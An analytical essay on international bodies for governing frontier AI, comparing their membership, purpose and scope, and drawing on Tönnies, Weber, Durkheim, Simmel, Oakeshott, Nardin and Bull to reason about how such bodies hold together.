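# International bodies for governing frontier AI: membership, purpose and scope

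## The bodies that exist and the choices their founders face

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build these systems. Since 2023, governments and companies have founded many international bodies to test the systems, study them or write rules for them. More may follow. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and raised the possibility of an international oversight body, as Stanciuc reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). The founders of such a body must decide who may join, what it is for and what it covers.

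### Few builders, many exposed countries

Money explains much of the concentration. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) says that until at least the end of 2024, only a few nations and large technology companies had the capital and data to develop frontier models. It cites an estimate of total AI investment that gives the United States $763 billion, China $97 billion, and France and Germany together $46 billion. Those figures are nearly two years old, and investment is only a rough guide to capability. The paper cites R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as a sign that building on open models could change who is able to develop frontier models.

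Frontier AI affects countries well beyond those where the money is. A company can train a model in one country, run it in a second and sell access in a hundred more. If it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which are all anyone needs to run the model), people everywhere can copy them, and some will remove the safeguards. A government with no frontier developer in its country therefore faces risks from systems whose makers it has little power over. The Dutch government's text of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which nine heads of state or government and nine companies signed in November, lists the risks that worry governments most: misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control over the systems themselves. The signatories agreed that no state, company or international organisation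 can manage all of these risks alone.

Some AI problems don't require international coordination. *Foundations for the future* (Stix, 2021) contrasts self-driving vehicles, which need common protocols between countries, with AI in one country's public services, which mostly doesn't. Countries will continue to govern much of AI through national law.

### Eight kinds of body

People tend to talk about "international AI governance" as if it were one sort of thing. It comes in at least eight.

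A national safety institute is a government-backed technical body that tests advanced AI and studies its risks. Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In some other countries, according to the Atlantic Council's *Want AI you can trust?*, independent research organisations or university partnerships play a similar role. When institutes from several countries agree to compare methods, they form a network. The main one has ten members, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), and the UK government coordinates it. Formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, it is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or NAAIMES. Members can still pursue their national interests within the network.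 NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses CAISI, promised that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in its discussions.

In a research consortium, states, companies or research bodies pool resources for a defined project while remaining separate. Seven European states launched one, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), on 2 December 2026. The Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) presents it as a public-private venture in "sovereign" AI research. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* describes a plan for a public consortium that would hold the states' computing capacity and be a shareholder in a non-profit laboratory, which would hire researchers and pick projects. Work should start in 2027, according to Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży*.

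An intergovernmental organisation is based on a treaty. The newest is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai. Its treaty was signed by 29 countries in July 2026, as Stan reported in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026). The number of signatories has since reached 38, according to Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026). Klerk.ru gives 26 November 2026 as the date of both the treaty's entry into force and Russia's decree approving it, so WAICO's legal status in December is not quite clear.

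The remaining kinds of body are looser. An expert panel reports on the state of knowledge and leaves decisions to others. The UN's panel grew out of the Global Digital Compact, which the General Assembly adopted in 2024. In a summit series, a host invites governments, and those that attend issue declarations. *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a Carnegie Endowment paper, recounts that the AI summits began in Britain in November 2023, when 28 nations agreed to commission a scientific report. A bilateral dialogue is between two governments, and Axios reported in September 2026 that Washington and Beijing had agreed to hold one on AI. In an industry forum, the members are companies. The major developers met in Britain on 4 December 2026, when the Ditchley Foundation published principles for responsible AI development, according to the Associated Press's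 *King Charles III and Tech Leaders Unveil Principles* (2026).

| Kind | Example in December 2026 | Members | Stated task | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National safety institute | UK AI Security Institute | One government | Evaluate advanced AI | AISI |
| Network of institutes | NAAIMES | Australia, Canada, EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, UK, US | Build recognised methods for measuring and evaluating advanced AI | AISI |
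| Research consortium | EFAI (launched, not yet operating) | Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Poland; private partners include AMD and Schwarz Digits | Research beyond conversational assistants, such as models of the physical world | Libnanews |
| Intergovernmental organisation | WAICO | 38 signatory states | Share AI experience and technology, align national strategies, run joint projects | Klerk.ru |
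| Expert panel | UN scientific panel on AI | Individual experts | Assess the science of AI | Kerry and colleagues |
| Summit series | AI summits since 2023 | Governments the host invites | Agree declarations and commission joint work | *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* |
| Bilateral dialogue | US–China AI dialogue | Two governments | Exchange views on advanced AI | Axios |
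| Industry forum | Ditchley gatherings | Major AI companies | Principles for responsible development | Associated Press |

The bodies in the table govern overlapping parts of one subject, and none has authority over the others. Political scientists call this arrangement a regime complex. The Carnegie paper predicted one for AI and gave reasons to welcome it. Different jobs can go to different bodies, each with the members that suit it, and work can begin without a treaty. The drawbacks are gaps, duplication and forum shopping, in which a state that dislikes one body turns to another or founds a rival.

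Experts disagree about whether the duplication among these bodies is acceptable. UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the founders of OpenAI have called for something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites. Kerry and colleagues think it is too early to consolidate and see the duplication as a benefit, since overlapping efforts serve as natural experiments and the others can continue if one fails. Both the case for dispersal and the warnings against it draw on the internet. Kerry and colleagues point to the technical bodies that keep its addresses and protocols working without a central authority, while the Carnegie paper uses cyberspace to warn of what happens when major powers fall out. They can both be right, because technical interoperability and the conduct of rival states are different problems.

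### Three choices that people run together

The first choice is whether to limit membership to entrants that pass some test (capability, values, region, willingness to accept obligations) or open it to any state that accepts the founding agreement.

Founders also choose whether to unite members around a stated task or shared commitments. Members of a purpose-bound body owe each other nothing beyond the task. In a body based on shared commitments, members profess common values or principles, and the tasks can change.

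Scope, the last of the three, is the range of matters the body may deal with.

Whether a body has limited membership is separate from whether it is purpose-bound, and every combination of the two has a real or proposed example. They are easy to confuse, probably because the examples that come to mind are small technical groups, which are both, and the United Nations, which is neither.

| | Limited entry | Open entry |
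|---|---|---|
| Defined task | NAAIMES: ten members, for the science of evaluation | UN AI Research Organization (proposed): research in the public interest, open to all UN members |
| Shared values | International Alliance for a Human-Centric Approach to AI: the EU and like-minded countries | Paris Declaration: principles and commitments for states and companies |

Of the two technical jobs in the top row, one belongs to ten members that have their own institutes, and Kemp and colleagues proposed the other. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law and AI, places that proposal among those that would include every UN member from the start. In the bottom row, the EU's alliance admits countries that share its commitment to fundamental rights, which Stix cites as an example of values limiting membership. The Paris text remains open to new supporters, according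 to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

The Paris Declaration's place among the shared commitments is the least certain of these classifications. It is a text with signatories, hardly yet an organisation, and it contains some specific promises, including a public repository of non-sensitive test results. It still belongs there because its signatories start from a "common responsibility" and cover a wide range of topics, from evaluation to the protection of whistleblowers. Entry is open, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but the governments of the United States and China did not.

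Bodies with limited entry can still add members. The United States and nine partners signed a declaration in November 2026 under Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI. Three more European states and the European Commission were likely to follow within a week, according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). A body can also be designed to move from limited to open membership. The Institute for Law and AI review describes a plan by Fischer and Wenger for a neutral research hub that like-minded states would found and later open to all.

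Scope can vary even when membership and purpose are the same. Two bodies with the same members could both be set up to evaluate AI systems. One might look only at cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, while the other might also cover privacy, data governance and the authenticity of content, all of which the Atlantic Council piece counts as part of trust in AI. The two bodies would need different staff and would face different disputes.

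The choices may still be related in practice. Kerry and colleagues expect the deepest cooperation among like-minded allies and only narrow common ground in broader groups. If they are right, a founder who admits a broad membership will be unable to achieve some purposes. That is a claim about politics, and it needs evidence because it does not follow from the definitions.

### What proposals would have these bodies do

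The Institute for Law and AI review covers 49 proposals for new international AI institutions and sorts them into seven models, by function.

1. Scientific consensus-building. The body assesses evidence so that governments can argue from the same facts, and it stops short of telling them what to do. The usual precedent is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Critics reply that almost two decades of multilateral assessments came before that panel, and that researchers who study digital technologies often can't get the data.
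2. Political consensus-building and norm-setting. States use a forum, such as the G7 or G20, to converge on a response or on informal standards. A very broad forum may be slow and settle for the lowest common denominator. A narrow one may produce a fractured regime, or see talks collapse over who got an invitation.
3. Coordination of policy and regulation. Here the aim is to align national rules, as the International Civil Aviation Organization does for air travel. Trager and colleagues would have a body certify whole jurisdictions, with trade barriers against those that fail.
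4. Enforcement of standards or restrictions. This is the "IAEA for AI", with inspections, licences or bans. One objection is that inspectors cannot safeguard software the way they safeguard nuclear material. Another is time: the IAEA dates from 1957 and gained its strengthened verification powers only in 1997.
5. Stabilisation and emergency response. The body would give early warning of incidents and coordinate the reaction, a little like the Financial Stability Board in banking. It might simply be too late once a dangerous system is in use.
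6. International joint research. Proposals for a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory, range from a fully open collaboration to Miotti's plan for the world's only advanced AI facility, with a moratorium on everyone else above a set amount of computing power.
7. Distribution of benefits and access. Gavi does this for vaccines. The difficulty is that useful AI and dangerous AI can be the same system, so sharing the one may spread the other.

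The list catalogs ideas, and the reviewers concede that they did not always assess whether the models would work. A single body can also combine models. The IAEA both carries out inspections and helps states obtain nuclear technology, which is one reason states accept the inspections. The reviewers ask whether AI might need a similar double mandate.

Stix comes at the problem from the design side, with three components.

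Purpose is what the institution is meant to do, and she describes four roles. A coordinator synchronises others' work. An analyser collects information and draws conclusions from it. A developer turns conclusions into policy proposals that governments are likely to adopt, and an investigator checks whether companies or governments comply with binding rules. An institution can combine these roles, which are listed roughly in order of increasing power. An investigator's power also depends heavily on whether it has a legal right to internal documents or relies on goodwill.

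Geography covers who the members are and how far the institution's jurisdiction reaches. She worries that a group of already powerful countries can amplify its own approach until outsiders feel they have to join, even where that approach suits them badly.

Capacity means equipment and people. An institution that can't run its own tests must rely on the developer's claims about what a system can do, which gives the developer considerable influence over the rules.

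Stix's components cover more than the three choices above. Her "purpose" includes scope, and her "geography" combines membership with jurisdiction, even though a body of ten states could easily make rules that bind companies selling everywhere. Capacity is the useful addition, since a founder can grant a mandate that the staff can't carry out. She also argues for taking care early because institutions are hard to change once they exist, and the first members set the direction.

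The founders of the next body could limit it to a few members with one defined purpose, or base it on broader commitments that many states could share. As the two-by-two table shows, they could also combine a few members with broader commitments, or many members with one defined purpose. In all four cases, they would still have to decide the body's scope.

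## Community and association in sociology

A founder who gives a body a task and asks nothing more of its members assumes that the task will hold them together. Sociologists have debated this assumption since the 1880s, mostly with families, guilds and firms in mind, so their conclusions need some care when applied to states.

### Tönnies's two kinds of bond

In *Community and Civil Society* (1887), the German sociologist Ferdinand Tönnies set out the classic version of the distinction between community (*Gemeinschaft*) and association (*Gesellschaft*, which his translators render as "society"). He starts from German usage, in which people have a community of language, custom or belief but form a society for business, travel or science. Parents warn a young man against bad society, but the phrase "bad community" makes no sense.

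The two kinds of group are based on two kinds of will. ReviseSociology's *Gemeinschaft and Gesellschaft (Community and Society)* (2025) explains that natural will (*Wesenwille*) moves people to do something for its own sake, or from habit, custom or moral obligation. Rational will (*Kürwille*) moves them to choose means to an end. New World Encyclopedia's *Gemeinschaft and Gesellschaft* adds that someone acting from natural will sees himself as a means to the group's goals, while someone acting from rational will sees the group as a means to his own. Either will can lead to the same act. A neighbour might help to mend a roof because it is customary, or because he will soon need help with his own.

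Community starts from a unity that its members did not negotiate. Tönnies finds its strongest forms between mother and child, between a couple, and between siblings, and he also finds it in the customs of a village and the religion of a town. Members of a community "stay together in spite of everything that separates them". In an association, people remain separate whatever they have in common, and nobody gives anything up without getting something he values more in return.

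He works this out for a simple exchange between two owners, who trade only if each prefers the other's good to their own. During the transaction, which may last a moment or many years, both want it completed, and to that extent they have a common will. For the same period, they treat the two goods as equal in value. Outsiders can still object that the price was wrong. He then imagines the opinion of society concentrated in a skilled judge, who weighs and measures and whose verdict rational people must accept, so even this simple exchange refers to a standard that the two traders did not invent.

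An association ends when everyone has delivered what they promised or when the parties agree to dissolve it, whereas a community has no set end. A community can weaken, as when a child learns to feed itself and no longer needs its mother, but habit, gratitude and shared memories may preserve the bond.

I think it follows from the 1887 text that a purpose-bound international body is an association, but not that a body based on shared commitments is a community.

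The governments that signed the Paris Declaration chose to do so after considering its text, and they can withdraw their support. Tönnies counts even a religious society as an association if it exists for some outside goal. His communities rest on ties that precede choice, whereas professing a value together is a choice. Founders who write values into a charter therefore cannot expect the loyalty that he ascribes to kin and neighbours.

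### Weber on degrees and doors

Max Weber reworked Tönnies's distinction in the first chapter of *Economy and Society*, applying it to relationships rather than groups. A relationship is communal to the extent that the parties feel, from emotion or tradition, that they belong together, and associative to the extent that it rests on a reasoned agreement or adjustment of interests. Most relationships are both to some degree. For example, a merchant and a regular customer may grow fond of each other, and relatives may calculate what they can get from the family.

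Weber held that reasoned agreement can serve either expediency or a value. He therefore classed a voluntary association of people who share a conviction, such as a sect that exists only to serve its cause, as associative. This kind of association fits a body based on shared commitments much better than Tönnies's community does, because the body's members have chosen each other for what they profess and may feel no other attachment.

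Weber (1947), in *Open and Closed Relationships*, calls a relationship open if its rules do not exclude anyone who wants to take part and is actually in a position to do so. It is closed to the extent that its rules exclude people, limit their participation or set conditions on it. By this definition, a network for testing AI models that admitted every state would be open, even if it had few active members because most governments have no laboratory that can run the tests.

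Members keep a group open when they expect newcomers to improve their own position, and close it when they expect to gain from a monopoly. Weber lists the main motives for closing:

- keeping up quality, often together with prestige
- protecting a limited supply of things the members consume
- protecting limited opportunities for profit

He observes that the first motive is usually combined with one of the others. An entry test that founders defend on grounds of competence may well maintain standards, but it may also reserve computing time or contracts for existing members. Medieval guilds recruited when they needed numbers for security and restricted entry when their monopoly had become valuable.

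Closure also comes in degrees. A group may require a qualifying test, a period of probation or a ballot, or it may let outsiders buy a share. Within a closed group, members may compete freely for its advantages, or the group may ration them or assign them permanently. If a member can transfer its share to anyone without the others' consent, the group is partly open again. A research consortium with private partners should settle its rules on such transfers early, since a partner company may acquire a new owner whom the member states would never have admitted.

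Weber's last distinction concerns whom the rules bind. A voluntary association (*Verein*) claims authority only over those who have joined. A compulsory institution (*Anstalt*), such as the state, imposes its rules on everyone who meets some criterion, like living in a territory, whether or not they agreed. An international body can be both. Governments choose whether to join, but once they turn its rules into law, those rules are compulsory for the companies in their territory.

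Robert MacIver, a Scottish sociologist of the next generation, thought that community and association were different kinds of thing. A community is an area of common life, such as a village, a country or, very faintly, the whole world. An association is an organisation that people set up within a community to pursue some interest. Associations are organs of the community, and none of them expresses the whole of its life. In his example, a crowd watching a fire becomes an association only when its members organise to put the fire out, and it stops being one an hour later. The anti-slavery societies likewise dissolved when slavery ended.

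On this view, founders cannot choose between creating a community and creating an association, because they can only create associations. They can, however, ask how much common life already exists among the people who will have to work together. In AI, there may be more of it among researchers, who read the same papers and use the same methods, than among their governments. MacIver pointed to international scientific and industrial unions as proof that common life crosses state borders.

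### Durkheim's objection

The French sociologist Émile Durkheim denied that contracts alone could hold a society together. He was arguing against the English philosopher Herbert Spencer, who thought that modern society rested more and more on free exchange.

1. No contract covers everything that may happen while it runs. Parties who tried to settle every contingency in advance would never finish.
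2. Rules that the parties did not write fill the gaps. Such rules also settle which agreements count, so that a promise made under threat does not bind.
3. The duty to keep agreements cannot itself come from an agreement, because that agreement would need another one behind it.
4. Self-interest cannot replace the duty. Interests change, and two people whom interest unites today may be enemies tomorrow.
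5. A contract therefore works only where there are already rules and trust that no contract created.

According to lecture notes for the University of Regina's *Sociology 318*, contracts are workable because a social order already exists. If that is right, a body formed purely for a specific purpose relies on a wider social order, whether or not its charter mentions it.

The first two steps are hard to dispute. The third works against anyone who thinks all obligation comes from contract, but it leaves open where the duty does come from. The fourth is weak, because two traders who expect to deal again next month each have a selfish reason to keep today's promise, provided each would notice if the other cheated. Self-interest can therefore sustain some of the promise-keeping that Durkheim attributed to morality. It is less effective where cheating is hard to see, or where one large gain would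 be worth the loss of all future business.

Durkheim's conclusion is also weaker than it first looks, because the "something wider" could be a court, a trade custom or a professional standard rather than a set of values that the members share. In *Division of Labor, Book 1*, he describes two ways a society holds together. Mechanical solidarity is the bond between people who believe the same things, and organic solidarity is the bond between people who do different jobs and depend on one another. Pope and Johnson (1983), in *Inside Organic Solidarity*, find his account of organic solidarity contradictory and note that he abandoned the concept in later work. These problems damage his history of modern society more than his argument about contracts, which does not use the concept.

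### With a court and without one

A group formed for a specific purpose can get by with very little in common if there is a working court. For example, two strangers in one country might agree on the sale of a machine. They have different religions, dislike each other and will never meet again. The machine doesn't arrive, the buyer sues, and a court orders the seller to return the money. Durkheim is right that their agreement depends on a good deal outside it: contract law, judges, and the taxes that pay for both. But they rely on the state for these, and on each other for hardly anything.

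The founders of a research consortium can sometimes choose to set up its laboratory under the law of one member state, so that the state's courts can hear disputes over salaries, suppliers and patents. Those courts will help much less when a member government loses interest and declines to fund the next phase.

If two governments promise to tell each other about dangerous results in their tests of AI models and one stops doing so, the other generally cannot bring it before an international court without its consent. Georg Simmel, a German contemporary of Durkheim, argued in *The Number of Members as Determining the Sociological Form of the Group* that some norms between modern states remain mere custom because the parties lack the unity that a legal order requires. The members' direct reactions partly make up for that lack. In this example, the government that still shares its results can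 stop sharing them, complain in public, or tell other governments.

Two other substitutes follow from Tönnies's account of exchange, although he was not writing about states. He noted that neither side of an exchange should come before the other. Governments could therefore exchange test results at the same time and in small batches, so that neither is ever owed much. This doesn't work for a promise to refrain from something for ten years, and it fails if one side hands over worthless results. The second substitute, based on his judge who weighs and measures, addresses the problem of worthless results. Governments that have agreed how to evaluate a model can tell whether a report is worth having, so the measurement network's work on common methods may support later bargains between governments that don't much trust each other.

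So the objection is stronger where there is no common court. The parties then lack enforcement and a common measure, and shared values are one of several possible remedies. They would matter most for promises that a member could break undetected, since the other members could neither measure the breach nor react to it.

### What changes with numbers

Simmel studied how a group's size affects it, and thought that going from two members to three changed a group more than any later addition. In a pair, each member deals only with the other. The group ends if either leaves, and neither can shift responsibility to the group or be outvoted. Simmel says this holds for pairs of states as well as pairs of people. The United States and China form such a pair in their dialogue on AI. Either government can end the dialogue alone, and each will know whom to blame if it achieves nothing.

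In a group of three, one member can leave and the other two remain as a pair, two members can form a majority, and one can come between the other two. Simmel describes several ways a third party can come between the others. A mediator passes each side's claims to the other without the anger that came with them, and the parties still decide for themselves. An arbitrator decides for them, so both must trust its judgement beforehand. Simmel prefers third parties with no stake in the matter to those equally close to both sides, and notes that medieval Italian cities often hired judges from elsewhere. By that reasoning, a state with no frontier AI company would make a good arbitrator between two states that have them, if it could find people able to understand the evidence.

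The third party can also pursue its own interests. Two rivals may compete for its support, and when they are evenly matched, even a weak state can set its own terms. Simmel cites small parties in parliaments and England's position between France and Spain. Worse, the third party may start the quarrel. Simmel reports that the Incas used to divide a conquered people into two halves under chiefs of slightly unequal rank, so that jealousy would keep the chiefs from uniting.

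Growth from a small group to a large one is more gradual, and Simmel thought it would be fantasy to put exact figures on it. In a small group, everyone can see what each member contributes and receives. A large group loses this and needs offices, representatives and written law in its place. It also has fewer common rules, mostly prohibitions. Simmel points out that the German Empire had a common penal code by 1872 but did not get a common civil code until about thirty years after its founding.

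His explanation is partly logical. Suppose country A forbids *x* and allows *y* and *z*, country B forbids only *y*, and country C forbids only *z*. A union of the three can forbid all three acts, because no member requires what another forbids. If A required *y*, the union would fail. The same conflict would arise over AI if one country required developers to publish their safety tests and another banned publication for security reasons. The three-country example fits badly with the claim that large groups have few rules, since the union forbids three times as many acts as any member does. But it does show why a broad body will find it easier to agree on prohibitions than on requirements.

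Large groups are looser in other ways. A big political party has to tolerate deviation because it contains so many sorts of people, while a small one can demand complete commitment. But some groups need to include everyone eligible, even if that makes them less cohesive. Simmel's example is the trade union, which every non-member harms by offering to work for less. A joint limit on training powerful models would also need every developer to join, since one outside it could carry on and take the others' customers. A body that compares testing methods, however, can do useful work with ten members.

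### From the theories to a body's rules

Each theory has consequences for four things that a founding agreement has to settle. The table applies them to bodies of states.

| Kind of group | Entry test | Obligations | Exit | Response to a broken promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community (Tönnies) | Existing ties of kinship, place or belief | Open-ended | No procedure; ties fade | Reproach, while the tie continues |
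| Association (Tönnies) | Something to exchange | What each promised | On completion, or by agreement | The others withhold their side |
| Closed voluntary association (Weber) | A test, ballot or share | Rules accepted on joining | Resignation | Loss of members' advantages |
| Organ of a community (MacIver) | The relevant interest | Service to that interest | Resignation; the body ends with its aim | Denial of the body's benefits |
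| Group united by likeness (Durkheim) | The same beliefs | Conformity | Looks like desertion | Punishment |
| Group united by interdependence (Durkheim) | A function the others lack | Performing that function | Costly for everyone | Repair of the damage |
| Pair (Simmel) | The other's consent | Each carries its full share | Ends the group | No third member to appeal to |
| Large group (Simmel) | Acceptance of a few basic rules | Mostly prohibitions | The group survives | Formal sanctions by its officers |

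Most of this is inference, because Tönnies, Weber and Durkheim were not discussing organisations of states in the arguments used here, and MacIver mentioned international unions without working out their rules. Simmel wrote about pairs of states and norms between states, but the entries for him on admission and sanctions are also inferences.

The last column rests on Durkheim's contrast between two kinds of law. Repressive law punishes acts that offend everyone's beliefs. Restitutive law, which covers broken contracts, mostly puts things back as they were. A member that fails to deliver promised computing time has damaged a project, and the sensible response is to make it deliver or pay. When a member of a body based on shared commitments breaks one of them, compensation doesn't resolve the others' doubt that it ever meant what it said. They can condemn or expel it. If they do neither, the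 commitment will come to mean less to all of them.

Durkheim also gives a reason to doubt very general declarations. He argued that likeness binds people more strongly when their common beliefs are intense and specific. When rules are abstract, each person has to work out what the rules require. Founders who soften a text so that more governments can sign it therefore weaken the bond between the signatories. A purpose-bound body can strengthen that bond by giving its members different jobs. If one member supplies computing power and another supplies the specialists who test for biological risks, both lose by leaving, but either can also halt the work.

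### The objection that real groups are mixtures

All these types describe extremes. ReviseSociology notes that every grouping has some elements of both community and association, and Durkheim admitted that nobody had found a pure example of either of his kinds of society. Simmel compared his concepts to geometric figures, which no physical object matches exactly. A critic can reasonably ask how these types help founders, who will end up with a mixture whatever they intend.

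Part of the confusion goes back to Tönnies, who treated community and association both as types of bond and as successive epochs. The 1887 subtitle of his book described it as an essay on communism and socialism as historical systems. From 1912, the Cambridge edition notes, the subtitle referred instead to fundamental concepts of pure sociology. The objection defeats any claim that a whole body is one type or the other, but it is much weaker against using the types to describe single rules. Founders write separate rules for entry, duties, exit and breaches, and each rule can lean towards community or association.

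Some mixtures of community and association are worse than others. Durkheim thought that societies could not keep assigning jobs by birth once work became specialised, because descent no longer matched the skills required. His historical evidence was poor, as later anthropologists complained, but the mechanism is plausible. An AI testing body that fills its technical posts by regional quota would face the same strain as its tests grew harder. Another awkward mixture is a body that admits members for their values but gives them duties that concern only a task. It turns away capable states for their beliefs, and then has no rule to apply when a member abandons those beliefs but keeps doing the work.

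Members' conduct also gives a rough indication of whether a body is a community or an association. If members keep paying after the task is finished, or help a partner that has nothing to offer in return, something other than exchange is holding them together. If they leave as soon as the benefits stop, their professed values did little to keep them there. A new body has no such record, so its founders would be prudent to write rules that work even if the members turn out to care only about what they receive.

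## Common purposes and common rules among states

Governments that despise each other still exchange ambassadors, and they almost never arrest the ones they receive. They follow the same rules on how to treat an envoy, but they have no joint project in doing so and don't have to approve of each other's way of governing. Political theorists have worked out this kind of arrangement, in which states share rules and little else, as a third possibility alongside purpose-bound bodies, whose members share a task, and bodies based on shared commitments, whose members profess the same values.

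### Oakeshott's two modes of association

The English philosopher Michael Oakeshott drew the underlying distinction in *On Human Conduct* (1975), where his subject was the state and its citizens. In an enterprise association, people join to bring about a result they all want. *International Society as Civil Association* (Hjorth, 2016) gives as examples a business firm, a football team, a university and a trade union. Someone has to manage the members' efforts, and the rules are there to help the members reach that result. If a rule stops helping a football team win, the team has a good reason to drop it.

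The members of a civil association recognise the same laws but don't seek a common result. These laws set conditions on how people act and leave them to decide what to do. Oakeshott's example was the criminal law, which forbids lighting a fire only when it is done "arsonically". People with no aim in common, even enemies, can all obey that law.

The two kinds of association also differ in why members must obey. *Civil Association and International Society* (Orsi, 2014) explains that the common goal creates the obligation in an enterprise association. In a civil association, a law obliges people because they recognise the procedure that produced it, whether or not the law is useful or popular.

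Oakeshott thought real European states mixed two ideal types, association under common rules and association for a common purpose. Orsi cites a notebook from around 1966 in which Oakeshott credited the Normans in Sicily with making the first modern European state. They kept the peace among Christians, Jews and Muslims and left each group to its own traditions. War pushes states toward a common purpose. A government that fears destruction treats its people and resources as means to victory and sets ordinary law aside. Oakeshott thought colonialism had a similar effect, since the early settlements were ventures to exploit resources, increase trade or spread a faith.

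Oakeshott did not think that states formed a civil association with one another. Hjorth describes him as largely a realist, someone who thinks that power governs international relations. But Oakeshott remarked in a footnote that eighteenth-century writers had thought of world peace in terms of civil association, while the twentieth century had turned it into "world management", concerned with distributing goods. He dated the decisive change to the years between the League of Nations and the United Nations.

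### Nardin's society of states

In *Law, Morality, and the Relations of States* (1983), the American political theorist Terry Nardin treated states as members of an association, which Oakeshott had declined to do, and described two relations among them. In purposive association, states cooperate for a shared end, and international law is a means to it. In practical association, they observe common rules of conduct while pursuing different and sometimes incompatible ends. Most of the basic rules are customary, having grown out of what states did and came to expect of each other rather than from legislation.

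*Ethics of coexistence* (2009; first published 1988), a discussion of Nardin's theory, argues that associations with a common purpose differ in kind from those without one, and not merely in how ambitious their cooperation is. Rules of navigation can be extensive and still let every ship choose its own port, whereas a joint venture may have one aim and hardly any rules. The founders of an AI body could likewise write detailed rules for how members must behave without giving them a common goal.

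Nardin also argued that practical association comes first, because a treaty about a shared aim binds states only if some earlier rule makes treaties binding. Durkheim made a similar argument about contracts. *International pluralism and the rule of law* (Nardin, 2000) uses the same reasoning against the theory that only a state's own consent can bind it.

Orsi argues that the purposive conception presupposes a practical society. This establishes that a joint project depends on some rules that the project did not create. States already have many of these rules in the law of treaties, so a new AI body would not have to supply them. Orsi also concludes that the purposive conception is self-contradictory, which seems too strong, because one thing can presuppose another without contradiction, as an orchestra presupposes a building.

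Nardin holds that the authority of such rules cannot rest on their usefulness. *Ethics of coexistence* explains that if a rule bound states only because it served their purposes, each state could decide case by case whether to comply, and no authoritative practice would remain. The article cites diplomatic immunity as evidence, since even states that blatantly violate it generally plead exceptional circumstances rather than reject the practice itself. This evidence is modest because excuses are easy to make, but a government that thought the rule had no authority would hardly need one.

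Nardin calls existing international law a mixture of rules of conduct with policy goals, administrative orders and devices for conferring benefits on particular recipients, so it is not a pure case of practical association.

### Objections to rules without purposes or values

One reply to Nardin is that living side by side is itself a common purpose for states that follow rules to achieve it. The political theorist David Mapel similarly argued that all laws are purposive, which would blur Oakeshott's distinction. Orsi answers that a law can have a point without prescribing what anyone should pursue. Civil law aims at peace and order by setting conditions on how people pursue their own projects. A highway code, for example, exists to prevent crashes, but drivers who obey it still choose their own destinations.

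I find that answer convincing, but practical association has an entry requirement. Nardin (2011), in *Middle-Ground Ethics*, states its basic principle as coexistence: states must not interfere with one another's independence except to resist interference. Each member therefore has to put up with the others' continued existence, as most rivals do most of the time. A government bent on conquering its neighbour cannot accept this principle. *Ethics of coexistence* raises the harder case of a state that sees itself as a religious community carrying out the will of God, and so does not regard itself as a member of international society.

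The claim that states can share rules without sharing values is harder to defend. *In Defence of Relative Normativity* (Tasioulas, 1996) examines a conflict between two conceptions of customary international law, each of which assumes a different conception of international society. Lawyers who disagree about what kind of society states form may therefore also disagree about what its rules are.

Nardin's later work gives the critics another argument. In *Middle-Ground Ethics* he derives just rules from the principle that no one should be made an unwilling instrument of someone else's purposes, and he extends that principle to relations between peoples. He also writes that only the liberal account of political legitimacy acknowledges the individual's right to independence. A government that rejects liberalism may well follow the rules Nardin defends but is unlikely to accept his reason for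 them.

Christian Reus-Smit, a scholar of international institutions, objected that every society of states had begun as a community linked by common sentiment, experience and identity. Orsi replies that the shared values were procedural and set no goal. A simpler reply would separate how rules begin from how they last. According to *Middle-Ground Ethics*, eighteenth-century observers already disagreed about what united the peoples of Europe. Some pointed to Christianity and similar systems of law, others to common international laws and diplomatic procedures. The rules on envoys have since spread far beyond Christian Europe, and nearly every state has joined the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations of 1961. Common values may have helped establish those rules, but states evidently keep them without sharing a religion or form of government.

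Members of a practical association must tolerate each other and agree, more or less, on what the rules require, but they need not have a joint project or give the same reasons for complying.

The same rules can also be more useful to some states than to others. *Ethics of coexistence* points out that desperate poverty can prevent a state from exercising rights it undeniably has. Similarly, a country with nobody able to investigate an AI incident would receive other members' reports but could do little with them.

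### How much agreement to expect

The Australian scholar Hedley Bull gave what is still the standard definition of international society in *The Anarchical Society* (1977). States form a society when they are conscious of some common interests and values, consider themselves bound by common rules in their dealings with each other, and share in the working of common institutions. Bull contrasted this with a system, in which states have enough contact that each must take the others into account. Two states whose navies track each other's submarines are part of a system, and they begin to form a society when they also accept rules about how the submarines may operate.

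Bull's definition includes interests and values as well as rules, and pluralists and solidarists dispute how much of this states can agree on. Pluralists expect a minimal code of coexistence, chiefly respect for sovereignty and non-intervention. Solidarists expect states to form a collective will and express it by jointly enforcing the law and monitoring how governments treat their own people.

When Bull drew this distinction in 1966, he sided with the pluralists. Orsi recounts Bull's three main examples of the harm done by solidarism: the League of Nations' action against Italy in 1935, the trials at Nuremberg and in the Far East on charges of starting an unjust war, and the Korean War, fought in the UN's name. Bull argued that these acts overburdened law and institutions and made them less effective at limiting conflict.

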